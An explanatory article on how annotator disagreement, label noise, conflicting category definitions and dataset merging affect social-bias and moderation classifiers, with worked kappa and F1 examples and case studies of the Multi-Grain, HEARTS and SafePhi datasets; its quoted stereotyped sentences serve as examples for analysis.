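# Label quality and annotator disagreement in classifiers that detect social bias, trained on merged public datasets

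## What these classifiers do and where their labels come from

A social bias classifier is a model that predicts whether a text expresses a stereotype or prejudice about a social group, and sometimes which group. For the sentence "Older employees struggle with technology" it should output "stereotype", perhaps with "age" as the kind of group. For "The older employees sit on the third floor" it should output "neutral", although both sentences mention the same group. Developers build these classifiers from sentences that people have already labelled, so how far a classifier can be trusted depends largely on those labels. Developers often merge several public datasets to get enough sentences. Different people labelled those datasets, under different definitions and for different purposes, so the merged labels contain mistakes, conflicting categories and unrecorded disagreements.

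Researchers use such classifiers to check the output of language models, for instance by counting how many of a model's answers contain a stereotype. Developers can also run them over training text, because language models pick up stereotypes from it. Online platforms can use them in moderation to find posts that a person should look at. An error in moderation can get a harmless post taken down. Errors in a check on a language model change the percentage of answers counted as stereotyped, which readers may take for a property of the model.

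### Stereotypes and their neighbours

A stereotype is a generalised belief about a social group that many people in some society hold. It can be favourable, such as "Asian people are good at math". *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) represents every stereotype as a group, a relation, an attribute and the society in which people hold the belief, because a generalisation that is common in one country may be unknown in another. An anti-stereotype is a generalisation that contradicts the stereotype about a group, such as "Football players are weak".

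The survey *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) follows the usual division in sociology, in which stereotypes are beliefs about a group, prejudice is a negative attitude or emotion towards it, and discrimination is action that puts it at a disadvantage. Hate speech is open hostility or insult aimed at a group. Toxicity is broader and covers any rude, threatening or hateful language, so "You are an idiot" is toxic even though it mentions no group.

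A sentence can therefore express a stereotype politely, or be vicious without expressing one, which matters for anyone who wants to reuse a toxicity dataset to train a stereotype classifier. Cignarella and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed don't keep to these definitions and use "stereotype", "bias" and "prejudice" interchangeably.

### From a sentence to a stored label

To add the sentence about older employees to a new dataset, a team first writes annotation guidelines, which define each category and give examples and rules for awkward cases. A rule might settle whether a sentence about "some older employees" counts as a stereotype. Several annotators then read the sentence and independently choose a category. They may be researchers, students or crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks on a web platform). Cignarella and colleagues found all three among the 15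 datasets they compared. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes three to five annotators per text as common practice.

Haber and colleagues (2023) give an unusually full account of this stage for their dataset of online attacks. They hired 14 annotators through the platform Upwork, screened and trained them, and assigned three of them to each of 15,000 comments. The annotators had to apply the guidelines and leave their own beliefs aside. All three agreed on whether a comment was an attack for 49.4% of the comments, and they split two to one on the rest.

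Suppose two of three annotators choose "stereotype" for the sentence about older employees and the third chooses "neutral". The team has to combine these judgments into a single label, a step known as label aggregation. The usual method is a majority vote, which would record the sentence as "stereotype". Where there are more than two categories, all three annotators may choose differently, and someone has to break the tie. Haber and colleagues also asked annotators to identify the language of each comment. They got three different answers for 3.9% of the comments and had an expert decide those.

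A majority-vote label doesn't show whether the annotators agreed unanimously or split two to one. Whether later users can recover that information depends on what the team publishes. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail in what datasets release. Most datasets contain only the aggregated label. Some give the share of annotators who chose each category (a soft label), some give each annotator's labels under an anonymous identifier, and a few also describe the annotators' backgrounds. Publishing only the aggregated label can lose a lot of information. In a dataset of emotions, Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each annotator's labels for "disgust" with the majority label and found very low agreement for 27 of the 82 annotators.

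Documentation is often thin as well. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 computational linguistics papers. Papers stated how many items the annotators had labelled for 86.0% of the tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34.1% and mentioned any annotator training for 18.7%. Reporting was no better overall in papers on subjective and social topics, including hate speech and bias. A team may have taken steps that its paper doesn't mention, but without those details, someone who merges the dataset into a larger one may be unable to find out what its annotators thought "stereotype" meant.

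### From the stored label to a test score

Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned from a large amount of unlabelled text. They then fine-tune it, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the stored labels. They hold back some labelled sentences for testing. Shejole and Bhattacharyya, for example, trained on 6,359 sentences, tuned their settings on another 903 and tested on 1,850.

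Precision is the share of sentences flagged as stereotypes that are labelled "stereotype" in the test set. Recall is the share of sentences labelled "stereotype" that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either is low.

Suppose a test set has 100 sentences, 15 of them labelled "stereotype", and a classifier flags 20 sentences as stereotypes, 12 of them correctly. Its precision is 12/20 = 0.60, its recall is 12/15 = 0.80, and its F1 for "stereotype" is about 0.69. For the category "not", it gets 77 of 85 sentences right, and its F1 is about 0.93. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all categories, here 0.81. Accuracy is higher, at 0.89, mostly because "not" is common and easy to classify. Some papers weight the average by the size of each category, which gives 0.90 here. Pandita and colleagues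 call a weighted version "macro-weighted" F1, so scores with similar names are not always comparable.

Even macro-F1 can hide a weak category. Shejole and Bhattacharyya fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model from 2018, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.85 over five categories but an F1 of only 0.58 on stereotypes, the category that matters most to a user. Its F1 on anti-stereotypes was 0.76, so the other three categories (two kinds of neutral sentence and general bias) must have averaged about 0.96. On the same data, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, a larger and newer model, scored 0.95 overall and 0.90 on stereotypes.

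All of these scores measure agreement with stored labels. If a test sentence has the wrong label, a correct prediction counts as an error, and a classifier that learned the same mistake from the training data gets credit for repeating it.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

The simplest check on the labels is to count how often annotators agree. Raw agreement flatters them, though, because two people who both choose "not" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

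κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each annotator kept their own overall proportions but spread the labels at random. Suppose two annotators, A and B, judge 100 sentences:

| | B: stereotype | B: not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: stereotype | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A: not | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 sentences, so pₒ is 0.90. Each chooses "stereotype" 15% of the time. By chance they would both choose it on 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the sentences and both choose "not" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so pₑ is 0.745. That gives κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61.

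The same raw agreement can produce very different values of κ. If the annotators had agreed on 45 stereotypes and 45 neutral sentences and split the other 10 as before, κ would be 0.80. If they had agreed on one stereotype and 89 neutral sentences, it would be about 0.11. Stereotypes are rare in ordinary text, so a dataset drawn from such text can have high raw agreement but a low κ. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had this problem when they coded papers. Their chance-corrected agreement was unstable for the rarest details and negative for one of them.

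Cohen's κ measures agreement between two annotators. Fleiss' κ works with any fixed number of judgments per text, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows missing judgments and can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. Haber and colleagues reported a Fleiss' κ of 0.314 for online attacks. Their vote counts imply that an average pair of annotators agreed on about 66% of comments, compared with about 51% expected by chance.

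For toxicity, *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.56 among trained student annotators and quotes values from 0.46 to 0.64 for three earlier datasets. Shejole and Bhattacharyya got Fleiss' κ values of 0.87 and 0.91, but their annotators checked facts from Wikipedia and sentences that a language model had written to specification. Sentences written to fit a category are probably easier to agree on than naturally occurring ones, so a high κ may reflect easy material as much as careful annotators.

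### Noise, variation and conflicting schemes

A κ of 0.61 does not show whether the annotators disagreed because they made mistakes or because they judged carefully and interpreted the text differently. Even a dataset with a high κ can cause problems when it is merged with another, because the two may define their categories differently.

Label noise means labels that are wrong by the dataset's own definition because of slips, misreading or faulty conversion. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the first sentence, a newspaper insert costs as little as 5 or 6 cents, and in the second it costs as much as $5. One annotator decided that the second followed from the first, explaining "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". At least a month later, all four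 annotators, including that one, reviewed the answer and rejected it.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators who have each judged carefully. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter suggests that only one side can be right. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this variation with the remark "You're being ridiculous." One annotator finds it offensive every time they read it and another never does, because they have different thresholds for what counts as offensive.

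Category schemes conflict when two datasets use the same word for different things. Cignarella and colleagues define stereotypes as associations that ascribe fixed characteristics to individuals because of their group. By that definition, "Our new accountant is 63, so he will never learn the software" contains a stereotype. Shejole and Bhattacharyya use "stereotype" only for a generalisation about a whole group. In their scheme, applying the generalisation to one person, as this sentence does, belongs to a separate category called "stereotypical bias".

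Error causes some annotator disagreement, but how much is hard to say in general. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked four annotators to label 500 items and explain each label, then to judge all the explanations, including their own. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels that annotators still stood by, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that most of the other annotators accepted. So error accounted for part of the disagreement, but much of it remained. These proportions may not hold for ordinary data, however, because the items came from a collection chosen for its low agreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a similar result for two datasets of human preferences between AI answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

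Adding annotators is a good way to correct slips. If each annotator has a 20% chance of a slip on a two-way choice, independently of the others, the majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time with three annotators, 6% with five, and 1% with eleven. This works only if the slips are independent. If the guidelines mislead everyone in the same way, a larger panel will repeat the mistake, and its agreement will make the wrong label look more reliable. Extra votes also can't correct errors introduced after annotation, such as a script swapping two labels.

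When disagreement comes from human label variation, adding annotators measures it more accurately but does not remove it. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a sentence a stereotype. A majority vote among three of them, chosen at random, would give the minority answer about 35% of the time, so the label depends partly on who is on the panel. A panel of 100 would show the split fairly accurately, but about 40% would still disagree with the majority. Weber-Genzel and colleagues cite ChaosNLI, an earlier project that collected 100 judgments per item and found that the variation persisted for most items.

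The number of annotators needed depends on the data and on the measure. Pandita and colleagues used simulations to compare a model whose answers matched the human raters' with a copy in which they had randomly changed 30% of the answers. On 350 conversations rated for safety, telling the two models apart with the fewest total judgments required 40 to 100 judgments per conversation, far more than the usual three to five. On a large set of social media comments, one judgment per comment was enough when the measure was accuracy.

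Adding annotators does not resolve a conflict between labeling schemes. A hundred people working from one definition could all label the sentence about the accountant "stereotype", while a hundred working from the other could all label it something else. Each dataset would show perfect agreement on that sentence, but the merged training set would contain it, or sentences much like it, with contradictory labels. Fixing this requires comparing the guidelines to find the conflict, then deciding which definition the classifier should follow.

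## How public datasets are merged into one training set

Merging public datasets gives developers more sentences and lets them cover groups that a single source leaves out. The table lists the usual steps in order. Each step can add errors that no annotator made.

| Step | What developers do | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing sources | Pick datasets that cover the groups and kinds of text they want | The original annotators may have answered a different question |
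| Converting formats | Turn sentence pairs, fill-in-the-blank items or phrases into single texts | A label that described a comparison or a phrase ends up on a whole text |
| Mapping labels | Replace each source's categories with a common set | Categories that the source kept apart become one |
| Discarding items | Drop texts that do not fit or look unreliable | The remaining texts are easier or more one-sided than real ones |
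| Removing duplicates | Delete repeated texts | Missed copies can carry contradictory labels, or sit in both training and test data |
| Splitting | Divide the texts into training and test sets | Close variants of training texts end up in the test set |
| Reweighting | Make rare categories count for more in training | Errors in a rare category count for more too |

Papers and dataset documentation show which of these steps developers took, although many leave some out. They can't show how many labels are wrong because of these steps.

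### Two sources written to test language models

In *Towards Auditing Large Language Models*, Wu, Bulathwela and Koshiyama (2023) built the Multi-Grain Stereotype Dataset from two crowdsourced datasets, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The merged dataset contains about 52,000 English texts, labelled for stereotypes about race, gender, profession and religion.

Crowdworkers in the United States wrote StereoSet on Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). They received a target term, such as "Arab" or "doctor", and wrote a context with three continuations: a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and something meaningless. Some items are sentences with a blank and three words that could fill it, while others have an opening sentence and three possible next sentences. Other crowdworkers then checked the labels.

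Researchers use these items to test which continuations a language model assigns high probability. McLaughlin explained in *Measuring Bias in Natural Language Models* (2020) that a model does well if it assigns higher probability to the meaningful continuations than to the meaningless one, but not to stereotypes over anti-stereotypes. The anti-stereotypes and the meaningless continuation are included only for comparison.

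CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one about a historically disadvantaged group and the other about an advantaged group. One sentence in each pair is more stereotyping than the other, and researchers compare the probabilities a language model assigns to the two. Because "more stereotyping" is relative to the other sentence, someone who read the sentence alone might not call it a stereotype.

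Shejole and Bhattacharyya argue that neither dataset is directly suitable for training a detector, because both were designed to evaluate language models and their sentences don't follow a strict definition of stereotypes. They also point out that both datasets lack neutral sentences that mention the groups, which a detector has to learn not to flag. When they reused StereoSet for their own dataset, they selected and rewrote its sentences by hand, whereas Wu and colleagues used rules to convert their sentences.

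### Following two items through the conversion

In the merged dataset, the text "Most bartenders are disconnected to their customers." has the label "neutral". It comes from a fill-in-the-blank item in StereoSet, presumably "Most bartenders are BLANK to their customers" with three words to choose from. The conversion puts each word into the blank to make three texts. The text with the stereotypical word, perhaps "friendly", gets the label "stereotype", and the text with a meaningless word gets "unrelated".

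StereoSet has no neutral option, so "disconnected" must have been the anti-stereotype. Wu and colleagues called this category "anti-stereotype" in their 2023 paper. In *Stereotype Detection in LLMs*, Wu, Bulathwela and colleagues (2024) listed the categories as "stereotype", "neutral" and "unrelated". They describe no new annotation, and their appendix still uses "anti-stereotype" in places. They almost certainly renamed the category without anyone rereading the sentences. A classifier trained on the result learns to label a sweeping claim about bartenders as neutral if it differs from the usual stereotype.

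The conversion can also mislabel items with an opening sentence, because it joins that sentence to each continuation, while the crowdworker labelled only the continuation. Shejole and Bhattacharyya quote an item that opens with "The producers are usually creepy in their interaction with coworkers." Its anti-stereotypical continuation is "The creepy people are usually volunteers for the elderly." The conversion rule combines the two into one text labelled "neutral", although the first sentence is an insulting generalisation about producers.

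From CrowS-Pairs, the merged dataset contains "Of course, the black man said, my wife is nothing", with the label "stereotype". Its partner is presumably the same sentence about a white man. Wu and colleagues probably entered the two sentences of each pair as separate texts, although the 2023 paper describes them as merged, which could mean that they were joined into one text. StereoSet has 16,995 items with three options each, which gives 50,985 texts. CrowS-Pairs has 883 pairs about race, gender or religion, which gives 1,766 sentences. The total is 52,751, exactly the size of the 2023 dataset, so Wu and colleagues also seem to have discarded nothing and removed no duplicates.

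For the 2024 version, Wu and colleagues write that they kept only the first sentence of each pair, the more stereotyping one. That dataset has 51,867 texts, 882 more than StereoSet supplies, which is consistent with this account. Dropping the second sentence avoided the question of whether "less stereotyping" means "not a stereotype", but it also removed the comparison that the pair was meant to provide. A classifier is now trained on a sentence about a black man labelled "stereotype" without the matching sentence about a white man, so it may learn to treat the mention of the group as a sign of a stereotype.

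Wu and colleagues labeled some of the sentences they kept "neutral", such as "Craig, his body guard, jumped me when he saw me." By the stated rule, this is the more stereotyping sentence of its pair. The label may come from a mark that CrowS-Pairs attaches to every pair. In most pairs, one sentence expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group. In the others, marked "antistereo", the less stereotyping sentence contradicts such a stereotype. If Wu and colleagues used this mark to label the sentence they kept, the "neutral" label describes the sentence they dropped.

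They then put 80% of the texts into the training set and 20% into the test set, keeping the mix of stereotype types and sources the same in both. Neither paper mentions keeping the three versions of a StereoSet item together. If each version were assigned at random, about 96% of the StereoSet texts in the test set would have at least one other version of the same item in the training set. The versions have different labels, so a classifier can't simply copy the label from one to another. But the test would barely measure how well the classifier handles contexts it has never seen.

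### The Expanded version and its κ of 0.82

King, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HEARTS*, added 5,334 texts to make the Expanded Multi-Grain Stereotype Dataset, which has 57,201 in total. To improve coverage of LGBTQ+ people and of nationalities, they took material from two more datasets built to study stereotypes in language models.

The merged training set includes 1,088 of WinoQueer's 91,080 sentences about LGBTQ+ people. It excludes sentences that substituted straight people for the original group, because a classifier trained on those might learn to flag every mention of a marginalised group. It also excludes near-copies that differed only in a person's name, and sentences with openings such as "I hate", which would reveal the label.

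King and colleagues kept 690 of the 6,781 short phrases from SeeGULL, each of which pairs a nationality with an attribute. They kept a phrase only if annotators had rated it offensive and majorities in both North America and the region concerned had called it a stereotype. Requiring both majorities probably made the labels more reliable. But the offensiveness rule removed phrases such as "Afghans loyal". The StereoSet material in the same dataset includes favourable stereotypes, such as "All the Chinese students were very good at math", so whether praise can count as a stereotype depends on the source.

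King and colleagues also had to turn the SeeGULL phrases into sentences. GPT-4 often refused because the wording was offensive, so they used the language model Mistral Medium instead. One resulting sentence is "The Yemeni terrorist was caught with explosives at the airport." SeeGULL's annotators had judged a phrase about a nationality and never saw this sentence about one fictional criminal.

All the new texts were stereotypes at this point, so GPT-4 rewrote each one as a neutral version and a nonsensical version. The Yemeni terrorist became a traveller "detained with materials" in the neutral version and a florist "caught with marshmallows" in the nonsensical one. For the WinoQueer sentences, the instructions allowed GPT-4 to replace a negative word with a positive one. It changed "LGBTQ people are abnormal" to "LGBTQ people are unique", which is labelled "neutral" but still generalises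 about the whole group.

Two-thirds of the added texts therefore got their labels from an instruction to GPT-4, followed by a manual review. These labels are easy to predict from the texts' wording. King and colleagues used word frequencies to train logistic regression models, which are far simpler than the usual classifiers. The macro-F1 was 95.6% when they trained and tested on the WinoQueer part, compared with 65.7% when they trained and tested on the original Multi-Grain texts.

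The nonsensical "unrelated" texts also affect the finished classifier. King and colleagues trained theirs on two categories, "stereotype" and everything else. "Unrelated" texts make up 32.8% of the Expanded dataset and "neutral" ones 33.1%, so about half of the second category consists of sentences like "Chinese food is panda," which few real posts resemble.

The conference version of *HEARTS* (King, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports high annotator agreement, with a κ of 0.82. The abstract and introduction give this figure without stating which texts the annotators judged, how many annotators there were, what question they answered or which kind of κ it is. The paper does describe a manual review, in which reviewers confirmed that the machine-written texts were correctly labelled "stereotype" or "non-stereotype". It refers to an appendix for the reviewers' guidelines, but the appendix does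 not contain them.

If the κ comes from that review, it covers at most 5,334 texts, or 9% of the dataset, and the reviewers may have known the intended label before they judged each text. It is unlikely to cover the original 51,867 texts, because neither Multi-Grain paper describes re-annotating them.

Reviewers could also reach a κ of 0.82 while disagreeing a good deal about stereotypes, because nonsense is easy to recognise. Suppose two reviewers sorted texts into three equally common categories, "stereotype", "neutral" and "unrelated". A κ of 0.82 would mean that they agreed on 88% of the texts. If they agreed on all the "unrelated" ones, they agreed on only 82% of the rest, and their κ for telling stereotypes from neutral sentences was 0.64. Without the missing details, the reported κ is not good evidence for the quality of labels across the whole dataset.

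### Ten sources and a shortcut to the label

Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, merged ten datasets into what they call the Unified Human-Curated Moderation Dataset. They used it to train SafePhi, a moderation model based on Microsoft's language model Phi-4. The target is wider than stereotypes and includes hate speech, slurs and sexism. They converted every source to two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", and kept the original categories as 49 subcategories. Of about 263,000 texts, 90% went into training, with this composition:

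| Source | Training texts | Share labelled "unsafe" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GoEmotions (Reddit comments) | 48,823 | 0% |
| Slur (Reddit comments) | 36,050 | 98.2% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 36,017 | 48.7% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 35,649 | 26.3% |
| Hate and offensive tweets | 35,014 | 83.3% |
| HateXplain | 18,167 | 70.2% |
| "Call Me Sexist, But" | 12,176 | 13.4% |
| Stormfront (white supremacist forum) | 9,750 | 11.1% |
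| Peace and Violence (protest tweets) | 2,822 | 35.0% |
| Occupy Wall Street tweets | 2,270 | 6.3% |

Several of these percentages result from the label mapping. GoEmotions annotators marked which of 27 emotions, if any, a comment expressed, but did not judge whether it was harmful. Machlovi and colleagues reasoned that anger or disapproval is not harmful unless it targets a protected group, and every GoEmotions text in the table is labeled "safe". These texts make up 38% of the "safe" class.

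The Slur dataset separates derogatory uses of a slur from non-derogatory ones, and from cases where the word has another, harmless meaning. Machlovi and colleagues list all three among their "unsafe" subcategories, so the merge discarded this distinction. Measuring Hate Speech scores each comment on a continuous scale, and they labelled everything above 0.5 "unsafe", so comments with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 now have opposite labels. Among the protest tweets, they labelled descriptions of force "unsafe", including one tweet that only reports that tear gas was fired at a crowd.

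Merging datasets can also duplicate texts. Machlovi and colleagues used the Social Bias Inference Corpus alongside the hate and offensive tweets and the Stormfront sentences, but the corpus already included some texts from those sources. Machlovi and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates, so a text included twice could have two different labels or appear in both the training and test sets.

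Overall, 54% of the training texts are "safe" and 46% "unsafe", and Machlovi and colleagues present this balance as an improvement on earlier datasets. But they reached it by combining sources that are mostly safe with sources that are mostly unsafe, so a text's source strongly predicts its label.

A model could label most of the training texts correctly by identifying which dataset each text came from and giving that dataset's more common label, without considering whether the text is harmful. The label would be "unsafe" for Slur, HateXplain and the hate and offensive tweets, and "safe" for the other seven. This rule would be right on 82% of the training texts, with a macro-F1 of 0.81, compared with 54% and 0.35 for answering "safe" every time. On the test set, SafePhi scored 0.89 and OpenAI's moderation system, which Machlovi and colleagues did not train on these sources, scored 0.77. If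 the test set has the same mix of sources, the dataset-based rule would score higher than OpenAI's system.

A real model can't identify every source perfectly, but many are easy to recognize. The Slur comments contain slurs, the Occupy Wall Street tweets have a particular hashtag, and other tweets concern particular protests. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever features help to predict the stored labels, whether or not they relate to harm. A random split gives the test set the same sources in similar proportions, so a model that infers labels from sources also scores well on the test. It will fail on a hateful comment that resembles those in GoEmotions, or on a post that quotes a slur to report abuse.

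How much SafePhi relies on such traces can't be determined from its score of 0.89. The sources differ in content as well as style, so a model that judged harm well would also give very different answers for Slur and GoEmotions. A large drop on new data is one sign of a shortcut. SafePhi's F1 was only 0.52 on OLID, a dataset of offensive tweets from outside the merge, although a different definition of "offensive" could also explain the drop.

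Developers can test for the problem more directly by training without one source and testing on it, or by comparing the model's accuracy on each source with the accuracy of always predicting that source's most common label. The second check is useless for GoEmotions because every example from it is labeled "safe", so always predicting "safe" is 100% accurate.

The shortcut is weaker in the Multi-Grain datasets. StereoSet supplies nearly all the original texts and contributes equally to all three labels, so recognising a StereoSet text doesn't help a classifier predict its label. Race may be an exception. King and colleagues moved most of StereoSet's "race" texts to "nationality", which left race with 0.9% of the Expanded dataset, or about 515 texts. CrowS-Pairs has 516 pairs about race, so the remaining race texts probably come almost entirely from CrowS-Pairs, where most sentences are labelled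 "stereotype". A classifier could therefore learn to label any text that mentions race as a stereotype.

Balancing the labels within each source would remove the shortcut, but Slur has only 654 "safe" texts, so using equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" texts would leave 1,308 of its 36,050 texts. Reweighting would keep them all, but each "safe" text would have to count about 54 times as much as an "unsafe" one, including any that are mislabeled. Neither method works for GoEmotions, because it has no "unsafe" texts. Someone would have to reread its comments and judge them for harm.

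## Why the same label means different things in different datasets

Developers who map several datasets to one set of labels assume that a category name means much the same thing in each dataset. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) checked this assumption for six public English datasets of harmful language. They concluded that most such datasets are incompatible because their creators defined equivalent concepts differently.

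### Six datasets of harmful language

The written definitions differ on whether a stereotype alone counts as hate speech. In the Waseem dataset of tweets, a text qualifies if it negatively stereotypes a minority. HatEval, which covers hate speech against immigrants and women, includes tweets that link a person's origin to laziness or crime. The Davidson dataset requires hatred of a group or an intention to insult or humiliate its members, so a calmly worded stereotype may not qualify. It also has a separate "offensive" category, and a tweet can't be both offensive and hate speech.

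The meaning of "aggression" varies just as much. In HatEval it is a subtype of hate speech, but in TRAC, a dataset of Facebook posts, it covers attacks in general, including indirect ones that use satire or insincere politeness. Fortuna and colleagues also repeat an earlier criticism of the term "abusive", although none of the six datasets has a category with that name. The criticism is that some definitions of abuse depend on the speaker's intention to harm, which readers can't always work out from the text.

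Fortuna and colleagues then compared the texts themselves. They represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts. They averaged the vectors within each message, then across all messages in a category, and measured the distances between categories. Hate speech in the Davidson dataset was close to that in HatEval but farther from that in the Waseem dataset. Waseem's "sexism" was closer to "toxic" in a set of Wikipedia comments than to "misogyny" in another Twitter dataset, although the researchers had treated sexism and misogyny as equivalent.

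These distances also reflect topic and platform, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the definitions. Two teams with identical guidelines would get different word averages if one searched for tweets about immigration and the other for tweets about football.

The same problem affects their other experiment, which ran Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google and Jigsaw, on all six datasets. Its F1 was higher on the Davidson tweets than on the Wikipedia comments, although the team behind Perspective had also released the Wikipedia dataset. But about 83% of the Davidson tweets are hateful or offensive, while 10% of the Wikipedia comments are harmful. A classifier that caught 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.88 on the first dataset and about 0.6 on the second, even if both datasets defined harm the same way.

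### The same articles under different definitions

To isolate the effect of a definition, researchers have to give people the same texts but different definitions. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues did this in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), using 300 news articles and four kinds of media bias. They wrote three definitions of each kind, based on existing research. "Linguistic bias", for example, could mean loaded word choice, grammar that hides who is responsible for something, or demeaning labels for people. Each definition had a short version and a long one with more explanation and examples.

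Wessel and colleagues recruited 354 people in the United States. Each person read six articles, using one definition for each kind of bias, and rated their agreement that each article was biased on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers also gave every article and definition to four language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B). The table shows the largest difference in average rating between any two definitions, and how well people using the same definition agreed.

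| Kind of bias | Shift among people | Shift among the four models | Agreement between people using one definition (alpha) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linguistic | 0.84 | 1.08 to 1.47 | 0.17 |
| Gender | 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Context (such as omitted facts) | 0.21 | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Political | 0.19 | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.56 |

For linguistic bias, the average rating was 3.77 under the word-choice definition and 2.97 under the demeaning-labels definition. (The difference is 0.80, though the paper also gives it as 0.84.) If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, about 57% would be on the "agree" side of the scale under the first definition and 36% under the second. A dataset built from these ratings would therefore contain many more "biased" articles under the first definition.

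Making a definition longer had little effect on the ratings and changed them detectably only for linguistic bias, by 0.26 points. More detailed guidelines are therefore unlikely to reconcile two datasets whose creators had different concepts in mind.

The choice of definition explained at most 4.4% of the variation in people's ratings. Two people who rated the same article under the same definition differed by 1.36 points on average, more than any shift between definitions. Changing the definition moves the average over many texts, but it doesn't reliably predict the label of a particular text. For three of the four kinds of bias, the definition mattered most for articles rated near the middle of the scale.

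The models were more sensitive to the definition than people were, except for Llama on gender bias. In merged datasets, the definition in the prompt may therefore affect the labels of machine-written or machine-labelled texts more than the same definition would affect a person's labels.

These effects may differ in size for social bias classifiers. The participants rated whole articles, while most of the datasets used to train these classifiers contain single sentences or short posts. Wessel and colleagues also made their definitions as different as they reasonably could, and they didn't test racial or religious bias. The closest match is gender bias, where one definition concerned stereotyped traits and another who gets quoted as an expert. The average rating was 2.02 under the first and 2.33 under the second, a modest difference. But the definitions in some social bias datasets differ more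 sharply than these two, for instance on whether an anti-stereotype counts as neutral.

### Guidelines that ask for different judgments

Two datasets can share a definition but have different instructions for annotators. Annotators following prescriptive guidelines all apply one reading, whether or not they agree with it, while those following descriptive guidelines give their own view. Wessel and colleagues cite *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger and colleagues, 2022), which found that the two approaches produce fundamentally different hate speech datasets from the same content.

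Suppose two annotators call the sentence "Women are better with small children" a stereotype and a third calls it neutral. Under prescriptive guidelines, the third annotator has probably made a mistake, or the rule is unclear, and the team should correct the label or rewrite the rule. Under descriptive guidelines, all three have answered correctly, and the team has learned that readers disagree about whether the sentence is a stereotype.

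After a merge, split votes from the prescriptive and descriptive sources look the same. A developer who discards every text with a split vote removes likely mistakes from the prescriptive source but minority opinions from the descriptive one. A soft label of 0.67 estimates the share of readers who see a stereotype in the descriptive source, but in the prescriptive source it mostly reflects how hard the rule was to apply. A single κ for the merged dataset would also be hard to interpret, because a low value is a warning about label quality in the prescriptive source but may accurately reflect differences of opinion in the descriptive one.

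Developers could analyse the two kinds of source separately if they knew which was which, but often they don't, because most papers don't release their guidelines. Some studies also mix the two approaches. Wessel and colleagues gave participants a definition to apply, but the statement participants had to rate began with "In my opinion". Haber and colleagues, by contrast, took a clearly prescriptive approach and told their annotators to set their own beliefs aside.

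### Generalisations and the people they are applied to

Stereotype datasets differ in how general a statement has to be to count as a stereotype. Shejole and Bhattacharyya first defined a stereotype by its group, relation, attribute and community. The published version of their paper, *StereoDetect* (2025), adds a time interval. Their example is Jews in the United States, whom people stereotyped as religious and uneducated at the start of the 20th century and as high achievers at the start of the 21st.

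Shejole and Bhattacharyya include the relation because changing it can reverse the meaning. One of their example stereotypes is "Iranian people hate Americans", and replacing "hate" with "love" would contradict it without changing the group or the attribute. The community and the time interval don't appear in the sentence, so an annotator has to know or assume them. Shejole and Bhattacharyya use the United States in 2020–21 for all their examples from StereoSet. Merging their sentences with a dataset from India without keeping the community and time interval could give the same sentence opposite labels that are both correct.

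Shejole and Bhattacharyya's boundary between stereotypes and "stereotypical bias" (a generalisation applied in a particular case, which they label "bias") is not always clear. One StereoSet item mentions Hispanic people in general, then continues "They love to dance." The researchers treat this pair as stereotypical bias, but they label their rewrite, "Hispanics love to dance", a stereotype. Most readers would probably take both versions as claims about the whole group.

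They also rewrite the anti-stereotypical continuation, "Many of them are rich", as "Hispanics are rich". This changes the claim, because the original could be true while the rewritten version is plainly an overgeneralisation.

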